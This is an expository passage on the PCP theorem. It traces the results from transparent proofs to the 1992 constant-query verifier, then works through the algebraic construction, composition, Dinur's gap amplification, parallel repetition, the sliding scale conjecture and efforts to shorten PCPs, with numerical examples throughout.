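If a verifier can check a proof of length 2^k by reading a fixed power of k bits, a similar method should check a proof of length n by reading a power of log n bits. In 1991 Babai, Fortnow, Leonid Levin and Mario Szegedy achieved this with "transparent proofs". Their verifier ran in time polynomial in log n if it received the claim in encoded form. Feige and his four colleagues, who found the clique reduction, left the claim in its usual form and limited only the number of coin flips and the number of bits read, each to about log n·log log n. Slightly earlier, Anne Condon had used a different kind of restricted verifier to show that another problem is hard to approximate, but her result received little attention.

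A verifier that flips log n·log log n coins can have n^(log log n) possible runs, which is more than polynomial. In early 1992 Arora and Safra reduced the coins to a multiple of log n and the bits read to slightly more than √log n. An unpublished manuscript then lowered the number of bits to (log log n)². Goldwasser, in *On the Work of Madhu Sudan*, recalls that it had seemed essential for this number to grow with the claim. Within months, Sanjeev Arora, Lund, Rajeev Motwani, Madhu Sudan and Szegedy reduced it to a constant, and the *New York Times* reported the result on 7 April 1992. Their paper relied heavily on Arora and Safra's, which was still unpublished, so both papers share the credit for the PCP theorem, Arora explains.

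| Date | Length of the witness | Coin tosses | Bits read |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 1990 | exponential in n | polynomial in n | polynomial in n |
| 1991, transparent proofs | polynomial in n | a power of log n | a power of log n |
| 1991, clique paper | polynomial in n | log n·log log n | log n·log log n |
| Early 1992, Arora and Safra | polynomial in n | log n | (log n)^(1/2 + ε), for any ε > 0 |
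| 1992, unpublished | polynomial in n | log n | (log log n)² |
| Spring 1992, five authors | polynomial in n | log n | constant |

The table leaves out constant factors, so it shows only how fast the numbers grow. For n = 2^20, √log n is about 4.5 and (log log n)² is about 19. (log log n)² is smaller only when n is above 2^65,536.

### The witness on a grid

A 3-SAT formula with n = 2^20 variables, whose witness has 1,048,576 bits, can illustrate how the algebraic PCP works. *Probabilistic Verification of Proofs* (Sudan, 1998) gives the main steps.

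The first part of the proof encodes the witness as a polynomial f, as in the earlier example with a million bits. This time the grid has five dimensions with 16 positions along each, giving 16⁵ = 2^20 points, so each variable of the formula has an address with five coordinates. The polynomial, called the low-degree extension of the witness, has degree at most 15 in each coordinate. Over a field of 4,096 elements, its table has 4,096⁵ = 2^60 values, which is n³.

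The shape of the grid is a compromise. The table below shows some possible shapes for the same witness, each with the smallest field whose size is a power of two and at least ten times the total degree.

| Positions per dimension | Dimensions | Total degree, at most | Values in the prover's table |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 | 20 | 2^160 |
| 16 | 5 | 75 | 2^50 |
| 1,024 | 2 | 2,046 | 2^30 |
| 1,048,576 | 1 | 1,048,575 | 2^24 |

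A grid with only two positions per dimension keeps the degree low and the line polynomials short, but it makes the table longer than any polynomial in n. *The PCP Theorem* (Beame and Sabharwal, 2004) explains that using about log n positions per dimension solves this. The grid then needs about log n/log log n dimensions, and if the field has (log n)^c elements for a fixed c, the table has about n^c values. The degree rises, so the verifier reads more, but still only a power of log n bits. The running example uses a field of 4,096 elements instead of the 1,024 in the table because the next step produces polynomials of higher degree.

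### One equation for all the clauses

A clause consists of three addresses u, v and w and three signs b₁, b₂ and b₃. A sign is 1 if the variable appears plainly and 0 if it appears with "not". Let C be a low-degree polynomial that equals 1 for every clause in the formula and 0 for every other combination of grid addresses and signs. Now consider the product

P = C(u, v, w, b₁, b₂, b₃)·(f(u) − b₁)·(f(v) − b₂)·(f(w) − b₃)

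If the clause is not in the formula, C makes the product 0. If it is, the product is 0 exactly when at least one of the three entries is true. So f encodes a satisfying assignment exactly when P is 0 for all 2^63 combinations of addresses and signs. A cheating prover could choose an f with values other than 0 and 1 on the grid, but this does not help, because a factor is 0 only if f has the exact bit that the clause requires.

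The verifier cannot check 2^63 values separately, so it adds them up with random weights. Goldreich notes that tossing a coin for each value, as in the quadratic construction, would take too many coins. Sudan's construction gets the weights from far fewer random numbers. P has 18 coordinates, five for each address and one for each sign, so the verifier picks 18 random field elements r₁, …, r₁₈, one for each coordinate. It numbers the possible values of each coordinate from 1 upwards. To find the weight of a combination, it raises each r to the number assigned to its coordinate's value, then multiplies the results.

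If P is 0 everywhere on the grid, the weighted sum is 0. Otherwise, the sum is a non-zero polynomial in the r's. Its degree is at most 246, because the 15 address coordinates contribute at most 16 each and the three signs at most 2 each. The sum is therefore 0 for at most 246/4,096, or about 6%, of the choices of the r's. Choosing the 18 r's takes 216 coin tosses, since each is a field element of 12 bits.

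Sudan has the prover write out a sequence of tables that lead from P to this sum. A more efficient way, close to Goldreich's version, is to use the sum-check protocol with 18 rounds. In a written proof, each of the prover's replies becomes a table entry, and the verifier uses its random numbers to find it. Each reply is a polynomial of degree at most 30 for an address coordinate, because C and f contribute 15 each, and at most 2 for a sign. The verifier applies the weights itself. If the sum is not 0, the prover passes all 18 rounds with probability at most 456/4,096, or about 11%.

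The last round leaves a claim about the value of P at one random point. The verifier computes C there from the formula, which it has read in full, and looks up f at three addresses. Each address is uniformly random, so it can read the table directly without self-correction. It also runs the low-degree test on f with one random line. One run reads the following:

- 15 polynomials with 31 coefficients and three with 3, which makes 474 field elements
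- three values of f
- one line polynomial with 76 coefficients and one value of f to compare it with

This adds up to 554 field elements, or 6,648 bits, which is 0.6% of the length of the witness. The verifier needs several runs to make the soundness error small. In general, the number of bits grows like (log n)².

The replies alone take up about 2^216 bits of the proof, a 66-digit number, although the witness has only about a million bits. The replies' length is roughly n^11, which is polynomial because the exponent does not grow with n.

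### Gathering the reads into a few answers

The next step would be easier if the verifier read the proof in only a few places, even if each answer were long. The prover can use curves to arrange this.

Suppose the verifier wants f at three addresses. It picks a random point and draws a curve of degree 3 through all four points. Along this curve, f becomes a polynomial in one variable of degree at most 3 × 75 = 225. A new table in the proof lists this polynomial for every such curve, so the verifier gets all three values from a single entry. As with lines, it checks the entry against the table of f at another random point on the curve. The first random point makes this other point uniformly random, so the prover cannot prepare for it. A false polynomial agrees with the true one at no more than 225 of the remaining 4,093 points, or about 5%.

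The full verifier reads 554 field elements from several tables. To reduce the number of reads, the prover encodes all the tables together as one large polynomial, and the verifier draws a curve through all 554 positions. The verifier then reads four answers: the polynomial for the curve, a value to compare it with, and, for the low-degree test, a line polynomial and another value.

The answers are long, though. The tables hold about 2^213 field elements. The grid that gives the lowest degree has two positions in each of 213 dimensions, and even then the polynomial along the curve has degree up to 213 × 554 = 118,002. The field must have more elements than the degree, so each coefficient takes at least 17 bits. The verifier would read at least two million bits, twice the length of the witness. The gathered answers are shorter than the witness only for much larger n, where a fixed power of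 log n is small compared with n.

### Composition

Arora and Safra introduced composition, which lets the verifier avoid reading these long answers. The outer verifier tosses its coins and works out which answers it would read and which combinations it would accept. The prover supplies an inner PCP for the much smaller claim that the answers in the proof are acceptable, and an inner verifier checks this claim by reading a few bits. The complete proof contains the outer proof and one inner proof for each of the polynomially many outcomes of the outer coins.

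The inner verifier must check the particular answers written in the outer proof. An ordinary PCP would show only that acceptable answers exist, so a cheating prover could use different answers in each inner proof, like the prover in the eight-clause example who hears the chosen clause first.

The inner verifier also cannot read those answers in full, or composition would not reduce the number of bits read. Suppose the outer verifier accepts a 1,000-bit answer only if the sum of its bits is even. Flipping one bit makes an acceptable answer unacceptable, and an inner verifier that reads only a few bits will almost always miss the change.

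The solution is to write every answer in the outer proof as a codeword. Suppose the outer verifier asks for four answers, all codewords have the same length, and any two differ in at least half of their positions. Making unacceptable answers acceptable then requires replacing at least one of the four codewords, which changes at least an eighth of all the positions. The prover may write strings that are not codewords, so we interpret each string as its nearest codeword. Replacing that codeword with a different one means changing at least a quarter of the string, or a sixteenth of the total. So whenever the outer verifier would reject, the strings in the proof are far from anything acceptable. Goldreich calls an outer verifier with this property robust.

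The inner verifier now only has to distinguish acceptable strings from strings that are far from acceptable, which is what a PCP of proximity does. Goldreich shows that a small addition turns the quadratic construction into a PCP of proximity. The verifier reads a random bit of the string, uses self-correction to recover the same bit of the solution encoded in the first table, and compares the two. This takes three more queries. If the string differs from every solution in at least a sixteenth of its bits, the comparison fails with probability at least 1/16, apart from errors in self-correction.

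If the outer verifier would reject a false claim with probability at least 1/2, and the inner verifier then catches the problem with probability at least 1/2, the combined verifier rejects with probability at least 1/4. Running the combined verifier three times brings the soundness error back below 1/2.

The argument also shows why the number of answers has to be constant. With 1,000 answers instead of four, replacing one string would change only about a 4,000th of the total. Arora and Safra handled many answers with an inner verifier that reads at least something from each one. Their outer verifier needed about √log n answers. Repeated composition shortened the answers but did not reduce their number, so the total number of bits read could not fall below √log n.

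### Two compositions

According to Goldreich, when an outer verifier that reads q bits is composed with an inner verifier, the combined verifier reads as many bits as the inner verifier reads for a claim of size q. It tosses the outer verifier's coins plus those the inner verifier tosses for a claim of that size.

We can follow the sizes for n = 2^20 by assuming that the algebraic PCP tosses exactly log n coins and reads exactly (log n)² bits, and that the quadratic construction tosses q² coins for a claim of size q. The resulting figures are much lower than the real ones because they leave out constant factors and the overhead of gathering the reads.

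| Stage | Coin tosses | Bits read |
|---|---|---|
| Algebraic PCP | 20 | 400 |
| Algebraic PCP composed with itself | 29 | 75 |
| The result composed with the quadratic construction | about 5,600 | constant |

The first composition applies the algebraic PCP to a claim of size 400. The logarithm of 400 is about 8.6, so this adds about nine coins and reduces the number of bits read to 8.6², or about 75. In general, the number of bits the verifier reads is now a fixed power of log log n. The second composition reduces these 75 bits to a constant number and adds about 75² coins.

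Without the first composition, the quadratic construction would have to handle a claim of size 400, which takes 160,000 coins. In general, it would take (log n)⁴ coins, so the proof would be longer than any polynomial in n. With both compositions, the extra coins number about (2·log log n)⁴. For n = 2^20 this is far more than log n, but it grows more slowly and falls below log n when n has more than about a million digits. This is enough for the PCP theorem, which limits only how fast the number of coins grows.

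Beame and Sabharwal do the compositions in the other order. They first combine the algebraic PCP with the quadratic construction, which gives a constant number of reads but too many coins. They then use the result as the inner verifier for another copy of the algebraic PCP. The claims this inner verifier checks are so small that the extra coins again number only a power of log log n.

The five authors never calculated how many bits their final verifier reads. According to O'Donnell, the rumoured figure was about a million, which is roughly the length of the whole witness when n = 2^20.

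## Dinur's method of amplifying the gap

In April 2005 Irit Dinur circulated a proof of the PCP theorem that does not use polynomials. It starts from an ordinary constraint system, in which a false claim may force only one constraint to be violated, and transforms the system repeatedly. Each round enlarges the system by at most a constant factor and at least doubles the fraction of constraints that must be violated, until that fraction reaches a constant.

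The procedure works on constraint graphs, which are systems where every constraint concerns two variables. Each variable is a vertex and each constraint is an edge, as in the colouring problem. Let u be the smallest fraction of constraints that an assignment can violate. For an unsatisfiable system of m constraints, u may be as small as 1/m. The main theorem in Dinur's paper provides constants C and α and a polynomial-time transformation with three properties:

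- The new graph is at most C times as large as the old one.
- If some assignment satisfies all the old constraints, some assignment satisfies all the new ones.
- Otherwise, every assignment to the new graph violates at least a fraction 2u or α of the constraints, whichever is smaller.

The constants depend on the old alphabet but not on the number of constraints. The new graph's alphabet always has eight symbols, so the constants stay the same from the second round on.

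### Sixteen doublings

Suppose a system has 2^20 constraints and the best assignment violates exactly one. Sixteen doublings raise the fraction of constraints violated to 1/16, if α is at least 1/16. The last column of the table assumes C = 1,000, a value chosen only for illustration.

| Rounds | Violated fraction, at least | Constraints, if C = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/1,048,576 | about 10^6 |
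| 4 | 1/65,536 | about 10^18 |
| 8 | 1/4,096 | about 10^30 |
| 12 | 1/256 | about 10^42 |
| 16 | 1/16 | about 10^54 |

A verifier for the final system picks a random edge and reads two symbols of three bits each. If it repeats this 72 times, it reads 432 bits in total and catches a false claim with 99% probability.

In general log₂ m rounds are enough, so the final system has at most about m^(1 + log₂ C) constraints. For C = 1,000 the exponent is about 11. The size is polynomial in m, as the theorem requires, but 10^54 constraints are far too many to write down in practice.

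Each round can increase the number of constraints by only a constant factor. If each round squared the number instead, sixteen rounds would increase it from 2^20 to a number with nearly 400,000 digits.

Each round has three steps. Here d is the number of edges at each vertex after the first step, and t is the length of the walks in the second.

| Step | Violated fraction | Number of constraints | Alphabet |
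|---|---|---|---|
| Make the graph regular and well connected | may fall by a constant factor | grows by a constant factor | unchanged |
| Replace edges by walks of t steps | grows in proportion to √t, up to a ceiling | grows by a factor of d^(t−1) | one symbol now lists up to d^(t/2) old ones |
| Compose with an assignment tester | may fall by a constant factor | grows by a factor that depends on the alphabet | back to eight symbols |

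The losses in the first and third steps do not depend on t, so a large enough t makes up for both and still doubles the gap.

### Making the graph well connected

An expander is a graph with few edges but no bottlenecks. More exactly, every vertex has the same fixed number of edges, and every set S of at most half the vertices has at least h·|S| edges to the rest, for some constant h > 0. A random graph with a fixed number of edges per vertex usually has this property, and there are also explicit constructions.

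The first step uses expanders twice. The first use deals with variables that may occur in far more constraints than others. Dinur replaces a variable that occurs in 1,000 constraints with 1,000 copies, one for each constraint, and adds new constraints requiring certain pairs of copies to be equal. If these pairs formed a ring, a cheating prover could give one value to half of the ring and another to the rest, and violate only two equality constraints. If the pairs form an expander with h = 1/2, splitting the copies in half violates at least 250. Any extra constraints the prover satisfies by giving the copies different values are therefore offset, up to a constant factor, by the equality constraints it violates.

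The graph as a whole may still have bottlenecks or even be disconnected. To fix this, the construction adds the edges of an expander on all the vertices and a self-loop at each vertex (an edge from the vertex to itself). The constraints on the new edges always hold, so adding them lowers the fraction of constraints that are violated. If each vertex had five edges and receives five more and a loop, this fraction falls to 5/11 of its old value.

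### Why walks meet more violations

The simplest way to raise the violated fraction u is to test several constraints at once. In a graph with 2^20 edges, a verifier that draws 100 edges independently finds a violation with probability close to 100u when u is tiny. But it tosses 2,000 coins, so a system with one constraint for each outcome would have 2^2,000 constraints. For a graph with m edges, the number is m^100.

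A random walk needs far fewer coin tosses. If each vertex has 16 edges, the graph has 2^17 vertices, so choosing a starting vertex takes 17 tosses and each step takes four. A walk of 100 steps therefore takes 417. The number of walks is still enormous, but it grows only in proportion to m, because 16^99 is a constant. In *Dinur's Proof of the PCP Theorem*, Harsha and Kenthapadi (2005) accordingly present the whole proof as a use of expanders to reduce the soundness error using few random bits.

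Each step of the walk crosses a uniformly random edge, so a walk of 100 steps crosses 100u violated edges on average, the same number as with independent draws. But if the violated edges lie close together, a few walks might cross dozens of them while almost all the others cross none.

An expander prevents this because walks soon leave any small region. Let λ be the second-largest eigenvalue, in absolute value, of the graph's adjacency matrix. The largest eigenvalue is d, and in an expander with self-loops λ is smaller than d by a constant factor. Dinur proves that a walk that has just crossed a violated edge crosses one again k steps later with probability at most u + (λ/d)^(k−1).

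If λ/d = 1/2, the second terms for k = 1, 2, 3, … are 1, 1/2, 1/4, …, which add up to at most 2. By symmetry, the same bound holds for the steps before the crossing. When u is as small as 2^−20, adding the crossing itself gives an average of at most about five violated edges per walk, among walks that cross any. The average over all walks is 100u, so the fraction of walks that cross a violated edge must be at least about 20u. A 100-step walk therefore finds a violation at least about 20 times as often as a single random edge does.

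### Combining contradictory labels

But this verifier reads 101 variables, and the next round needs constraints on two. Dinur solves this with an operation called graph powering. The new graph has the same vertices, but each vertex's label now lists values for all the vertices within t/2 steps of it. The paper calls these values the vertex's opinions. Every walk of t steps becomes an edge between its two ends. The constraint on that edge requires the two labels to agree on every vertex they both list, and to satisfy every old constraint between a vertex on one list and a vertex on the other.

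An honest prover copies the values from one satisfying assignment into all the labels. A cheating prover may give the same vertex different values in different labels. The analysis extracts a single assignment by plurality, giving each vertex v the value that appears for it most often in the label at the end of a random walk of t/2 steps from v.

The plurality assignment is an assignment to the old graph, so it violates at least a fraction u of the old constraints. Suppose a walk crosses a violated edge from a to b. If the label at the start of the walk gives a its plurality value and the label at the end gives b its plurality value, the two labels contain a forbidden pair, so the new constraint fails.

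For an edge halfway along the walk, each of these conditions holds with probability at least about 1/8, because the most common of eight values must come up at least an eighth of the time. Once the middle edge is fixed, the two halves of the walk are independent, so both conditions hold with probability at least about 1/64, and a constant probability is enough for the argument.

Most edges on a walk are not halfway along. If t is 200, an edge at step 30 is 29 steps from the start and 170 from the end, while the plurality value comes from walks of exactly 100 steps. The self-loops help with edges close to the middle. The number of steps a walk takes on loops varies by roughly √t, so two walks from the same vertex whose lengths differ by less than about √t have similar distributions of endpoints. The proof counts only violations in the middle √(2t) steps, which are steps 91 to 110 when t =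 200, so the gain is proportional to √t instead of t.

Jaikumar Radhakrishnan found a variant that recovers the full factor of t, which is the best possible up to a constant. In this variant, the walk stops after each step with probability 1/t instead of having a fixed length. The remaining length has the same distribution however far the walk has gone, so every position along it can be treated the same way. Maymounkov's *On Radhakrishnan's Proof of PCP Gap Amplification* shortens the analysis further by initially assuming that every label lists values for all the vertices in the graph.

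Dinur states the √t result for every t, but the printed argument fails for short walks. Park and Fan (2026), in *Zero Knowledge for Free up to Linear Query Bounds*, give an example with t = 2. Five vertices are all joined to each other, and no two of them may both have the value a. Every label lists b for its own vertex and a for the other four. The plurality value at every vertex is then a, which violates all ten constraints. But the argument counts a two-step walk only if the label at one of its ends gives that end its plurality value. No label does, so the argument counts no failing walks. Park and Fan prove the result for large t of a suitable form, which is enough because t can be chosen freely in the proof. They also correct five other points in the printed proofs, and the theorem still holds after all six corrections.

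### Shrinking the alphabet

Powering makes the labels long. With 16 edges per vertex and walks of only four steps, a label lists up to 256 values, or 768 bits. Another round without shrinking the labels would multiply this length by 256 again. After log₂ m rounds, a single label could be longer than the original witness, and the verifier would have to read two labels.

Composition brings the alphabet back to eight symbols. As in the 1992 proof, a smaller PCP checks each long answer. Here it is an assignment tester, which is a PCP of proximity written as a constraint graph. The graph's variables are the bits to be checked and some new ones. If at least a fraction δ of the bits would have to change to meet the condition, at least a fraction εδ of the constraints fail, whatever values the new variables take. The constant ε does not depend on the condition.

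The tester runs on each edge of the powered graph. The prover again writes the labels as codewords, so labels that violate an edge are far from acceptable ones. If any two codewords differ in at least a fraction ρ of their bits, at least a fraction ρ/4 of the bits at the two ends of a violated edge would have to change to make the labels acceptable, so at least a fraction ερ/4 of the tester's constraints fail. This loss does not depend on the length of the labels, so it is the same for every t.

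Each condition concerns a number of bits that does not grow with m, so the tester can be extremely inefficient. The quadratic construction works, and Pich's version of the proof uses it. Dinur's paper uses the long code, which is even longer. It encodes a string of s bits by listing the value of every yes-or-no function of those bits. There are 2^(2^s) such functions, or about 4.3 billion for five bits. Two 768-bit labels come to at least 1,536 bits after encoding, so the long code lists at least 2^(2^1,536) values, which is still a constant number.

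The test for the long code reads three bits, but the next round needs constraints on two variables. Dinur therefore adds a variable for every outcome of the test's coin tosses. Each new variable holds all three bits, so the alphabet has eight symbols. Three constraints each compare this variable with one of the three positions. This step shrinks the gap by at most another factor of three, because a false triple must disagree with at least one of the positions.

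### How large the constants are

For a round to double the violated fraction, the gain from powering must be at least twice the combined loss from the other two steps. Park and Fan calculated the best bounds the repaired analysis can give. Preparing the graph can shrink the fraction by a factor of 8 and composition by a factor of 96, while powering increases it by a factor of at most √t/4,096. So √t must be at least 2 × 8 × 96 × 4,096 = 6,291,456, which means the walks need at least about 40 trillion steps.

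The ceiling α is then at most about one in 2.5 trillion. In the system with 2^20 constraints, a single violation is already about one in a million, well above this ceiling, so with these constants the theorem guarantees nothing useful for that system. The sixteen doublings show only how the iteration works. The growth factor C is also far larger than the 1,000 in the table. Written in binary, it would have at least 2^(6·2^t) digits, with t around 40 trillion.

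These figures limit what can be proved with this analysis, but Park and Fan stress that they don't limit gap amplification itself. The transformation may do much better than anyone has shown. The figures also don't affect the PCP theorem, which requires only that some constants exist.

Even with better constants, powering stops increasing the violated fraction once it is a constant, as an example by Andrej Bogdanov shows. Parallel repetition, which groups the old variables and constraints into tuples of length ℓ, can push the fraction towards 1. But it raises the number of constraints to the power ℓ, so it cannot replace powering in the early rounds. Dinur describes powering as a version of parallel repetition that keeps only a small, carefully chosen selection of the tuples.

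### Comparison with the algebraic proof

The 1992 proof gets its constant gap from one powerful algebraic transformation, and most of the work after that goes into reducing the number of bits read. In Dinur's proof, each check reads only two symbols from the start, and the gap is raised gradually. Dinur credits the overall plan partly to Omer Reingold's algorithm, which uses very little memory to decide whether two points in a network are connected. Like Dinur's proof, the algorithm makes logarithmically many small improvements to a graph. Dinur and Reingold had already tried an iterative construction of PCPs in 2004, but the proofs it produced were longer than polynomial.

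Radhakrishnan and Sudan call Dinur's 2005 proof "dramatically simple". Specialists had found the original proof hard to follow. In *Reading Messy Proofs* (Computational Complexity, 2026), Lance Fortnow, whose work on interactive proofs had helped lead to the theorem, admits that he gave up on fully understanding the original. He calls Dinur's the most famous case of a better proof arriving later. Her proof is simpler in its plan than in its details, as the six corrections show.

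Dinur's method is, however, less efficient than the 1992 verifier. Park and Fan find that its analysis requires at least ten trillion bits, compared with an estimated million for the earlier verifier. Proofs built from scratch with Dinur's method are also extremely long, because the factor C applies in each of about log₂ m rounds. Amplification lengthens the proof much less when the starting gap is already fairly large, so the shortest constant-query PCPs begin with an algebraic construction and use only a few rounds of amplification.

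The polynomial method also handles witnesses of exponential length, because a verifier can work with a few values of a polynomial without writing out the rest. Dinur's procedure, as stated, does not, because it writes out the whole graph in every round. But it also amplifies assignment testers, which leads to PCPs of proximity and locally testable codes. Oded Goldreich and Or Meir later found and fixed a gap in the proof of that extension.

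A more recent use of gap amplification is in zero-knowledge PCPs, where anyone who makes at most b queries learns nothing except that the claim is true. Each symbol in the new proof is a function of a bounded number of symbols in the old one, so reading a few symbols after a round reveals no more than reading a somewhat larger number before it. If the original PCP is zero-knowledge, the amplified one therefore is too, for a smaller b. Park and Fan, who credit this observation to earlier work, use it to build zero-knowledge PCPs whose verifiers read a constant number of bits. For b up to the time T that an ordinary check of the witness takes, their proofs are longer than T by a factor of only a power of log T.

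Logicians have asked how much mathematics Dinur's proof requires. Pich carried it out in PV₁, a weak theory of arithmetic that roughly captures reasoning about objects a computer can handle in polynomial time. The expanders were the hardest part, because the usual proofs of their properties rely on eigenvalues and real vector spaces, and it was unclear whether PV₁ could express these. Pich used approximations instead and proved slightly weaker properties that still suffice for the PCP theorem. Pich's formalisation is a proof on paper. The Lean version by Amireddy and colleagues is machine-checked, but it formalises their own algebraic proof, not Dinur's.

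## Choosing the number of queries, the error and the length

Dinur's analysis requires at least ten trillion queries, and the 1992 verifier makes perhaps a million. Both satisfy the PCP theorem, which only requires the number of queries to be constant. Anyone who wants to use a PCP has to choose the number of queries, the soundness error, the alphabet size and the length of the proof. Improving one usually makes another worse.

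Two limits on the error hold for every design, provided that each outcome of the coin tosses has at least one set of answers the verifier would accept. First, if the verifier reads b bits in total, a string of random bits passes with probability at least 2^−b. An error of one in a million therefore requires at least 20 bits, whether read as single bits or as two symbols from an alphabet of 1,024. Second, if the verifier tosses r coins, the error is at least 2^−r, because a prover can write a proof that passes on one chosen outcome.

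### Repeating the check in parallel

Running the verifier k times on the same proof lowers the error from s to s^k without lengthening the proof, but it multiplies the number of queries by k. Twenty runs of a two-query verifier make 40 queries, so each corresponding constraint involves 40 variables. This is acceptable for checking a proof, but not for the many hardness results that start from label cover, where each constraint involves only two variables.

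Parallel repetition lowers the error while keeping the number of queries at two. It turns a label cover network into a new one in which each node is a list of t old nodes from the same side, and each label is a list of t old labels. The verifier picks t old links at random, reads one label for the list of left ends and one for the list of right ends, and accepts if all t pairs are allowed. The new network is much larger. With t = 10, a network with a million links and eight labels becomes one with 10^60 links and about 1.07 billion labels.

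The error can stay above s^t, the value it has when the runs are separate, because the label for a list can depend on the whole list. Uriel Feige found a small example with two nodes on the left, numbered 0 and 1, two on the right with the same numbers, and all four links between the sides. A label names a side and a bit, such as "left, 0". A link's constraint holds if both its nodes have the same label and the label's bit is the number of the node on the named side. The best labelling satisfies two of the four links, so s = 1/2.

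If we repeat this twice, we can label the left list (x₁, x₂) with "left, x₁" and "right, x₁", and the right list (y₁, y₂) with "left, y₂" and "right, y₂". Both constraints then hold whenever x₁ = y₂, which happens half the time. The error is still 1/2, not 1/4, although the network has grown.

Ran Raz proved in the 1990s that the error still falls exponentially once t is large enough. *Quasi-Linear Size PCPs with Small Soundness from HDX* (Bafna, Minzer and colleagues, 2024) states his theorem as follows. If every labelling violates at least a fraction ε of the constraints, then every labelling of the t-fold network satisfies at most a fraction (1 − ε′)^t, where ε′ is a fixed polynomial in ε. For any constant target error, a constant t is enough and the size stays polynomial.

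The alphabet grows along with the size. Minzer and Zheng, in *Near Optimal Alphabet-Soundness Tradeoff PCPs* (2024), note that the PCP theorem and parallel repetition together give an error of R^(−γ) for an alphabet of R symbols, for some constant γ > 0. If a network with eight labels had an error of 1/2 and repetition worked at the ideal rate, γ would be 1/3. Random labels satisfy about 1/R of the constraints, so γ can't exceed 1. Minzer and Zheng came close to that limit, with an error of 1/R^(1−ε) for any ε > 0 and large enough R. In exchange, they gave up perfect completeness, so a true claim guarantees only a labelling that satisfies almost all the constraints.

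The same two researchers extended this to k queries in *Near Optimal Hardness of Approximating k-CSP* (2025), with an error of 1/R^(k−1−ε). For three queries and an alphabet of R = 1,024 symbols, the error approaches about one in a million as ε approaches 0. The previous bound was about three in a thousand, ignoring a constant factor.

### The sliding scale conjecture

These errors are all constants, but some applications need an error that shrinks as the claim grows. To reach an error of about 1/n, a verifier has to repeat roughly log n times. With separate runs, the number of queries then grows with n, and parallel repetition makes a network of size about n^(log n), which is 2^400 for n = 2^20.

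In 1993 Mihir Bellare, Shafi Goldwasser, Carsten Lund and Alexander Russell proposed the sliding scale conjecture. It says that, for some constant c > 0, any error δ down to 1/n^c can be achieved by a verifier with O(log n) coins, a constant number of queries and an alphabet whose size is a fixed power of 1/δ. The error could not be much smaller with that many coins, since c·log₂ n coins never give an error below 1/n^c.

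Irit Dinur and four colleagues came close to the conjecture in 1999. According to *SVP_p is Deterministically NP-Hard for all p > 2* (2025), they showed that for every constant ε > 0, a constant number of queries is enough for an error of 2^(−Θ((log n)^(1−ε))), with an alphabet of matching size. For n = 2^10,000 and ε = 1/4, ignoring constants, this error is 2^−1,000, while the conjectured error is about 2^−10,000. The number of queries also grows as ε shrinks.

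The difference matters for lattice problems. A lattice is the set of all whole-number combinations of some given vectors, and the shortest vector problem is to find its shortest non-zero vector. When length is measured by the p-norm with p above 2 (the p-th root of the sum of the p-th powers of the coordinates' absolute values), the 2025 paper proves that approximating the shortest length within a factor of 2^((log n)^(1−ε)) is NP-hard. If the sliding scale conjecture holds, the factor rises to a fixed power of n.

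The conjecture was still unproved when that paper appeared in November 2025, and it is not among the theoretical computer science results listed in the *OpenAI Math Collection* of October 2026. However, Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, lists an August 2026 result with a hardness factor that is a power of n for a related problem, the closest vector problem, which asks for the lattice point nearest to a given target.

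### From large polynomials to n·polylog(n)

The sum-check replies in the algebraic example took roughly n^11 bits. Researchers started shortening PCPs almost as soon as the theorem was proved. In 1994 Alexander Polishchuk and Daniel Spielman reached a length of n^(1+c) for any c > 0, though the gap shrinks as c does. In *Small PCPs with low query complexity* (2000), Harsha and Sudan achieved a soundness error near 1/2 with 16 queried bits and proofs slightly longer than n³. They remarked that nobody could rule out a nearly linear PCP with three queries.

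Ben-Sasson, Goldreich and colleagues (2005) reduced the length to n·exp((log n)^ε) with a constant number of queries, for any ε > 0. Eli Ben-Sasson and Madhu Sudan then replaced the extra factor with a power of log n, giving a quasilinear length of n·polylog(n).

One method encodes the witness with a Reed–Solomon code, so the verifier has to check that a table is close to a polynomial f of degree below n. Let m = √n. Then f(x) equals Q(x, x^m) for some polynomial Q with degree below m in each of its two variables. The prover adds a table of Q on a grid, and the verifier picks a random row or column and checks that it has degree below m. This is the same problem with √n in place of n, so the prover can repeat the step. Starting from degree 2^64, six square roots bring the degree down to 2. Each level multiplies the length by a constant, so about log log n levels together multiply it by a power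 of log n.

The chance of catching an error also drops by a constant factor at each level. To compensate, the verifier must read a power of log n bits. Dinur's amplification removes this need. Suppose the starting gap is 1/(log n)², or 1/4,096 for n = 2^64. About 12 doublings are enough, compared with 64 for a gap of 1/n. If each round multiplies the length by C, the total factor is C^(2·log log n) = (log n)^(2·log C), which is again a power of log n.

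Nobody has reached linear length with a constant number of queries. In October 2026, Park and Fan still gave T·polylog(T) as the shortest known length, where T is the time an ordinary check of the witness takes. Linear length is possible if the verifier may read more. For any fixed ε > 0, Kopparty, Meir, Stichtenoth and colleagues built PCPs for circuit satisfiability that have length O(n) and use n^ε queries. With n = 2^40 and ε = 1/4, that is about a thousand queries, ignoring constant factors.

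Shortening a proof can also weaken soundness. According to *Sound 3-query PCPPs are long* (2009), a verifier that reads three bits of a PCP of proximity needs a proof of exponential length to get the best possible soundness. But with a larger alphabet, Gur and colleagues build three-query PCPs of proximity with quasilinear length and arbitrarily small error, at least for strings that differ almost everywhere from every valid string.

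### Two queries, a small error and a short proof

For ordinary PCPs, too, the hard part was getting a small error while keeping the proof short. Parallel repetition makes the proof too long, and Bogdanov's example shows that Dinur's graph powering can't reduce the error below 1/2. In 2008 Dana Moshkovitz and Raz constructed PCPs with two queries, an error that tends to zero, and length n·2^(Θ(√log n)). The factor 2^(Θ(√log n)) eventually exceeds every power of log n, and the alphabet grows quickly as the error shrinks.

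In 2024, Bafna and colleagues combined nearly linear length with arbitrarily small constant error. For every δ > 0, they turn a 3-SAT formula of size n into a label cover network with a constant-size alphabet and size at most n·(log n)^C, where C depends only on δ. If the formula is satisfiable, some labelling satisfies all the constraints, and otherwise no labelling satisfies more than a fraction δ of them.

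The construction starts from a redundant encoding of an assignment, in which the prover lists the values of the variables in every set of size k. The verifier picks two sets that share about √k variables and compares the shared values. If the lists pass this test with even a small probability δ, some single assignment agrees with a noticeable fraction of the lists on 99% of their entries. But the encoding is very long, since a million variables have more than 10^53 sets of size 10.

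A high-dimensional expander gives a much smaller selection of sets for which the test still works. It generalises an expander graph from pairs of vertices to larger sets, and both the whole structure and the neighbourhood of each vertex must be well connected. The number of sets is only a power of log n times the number of variables.

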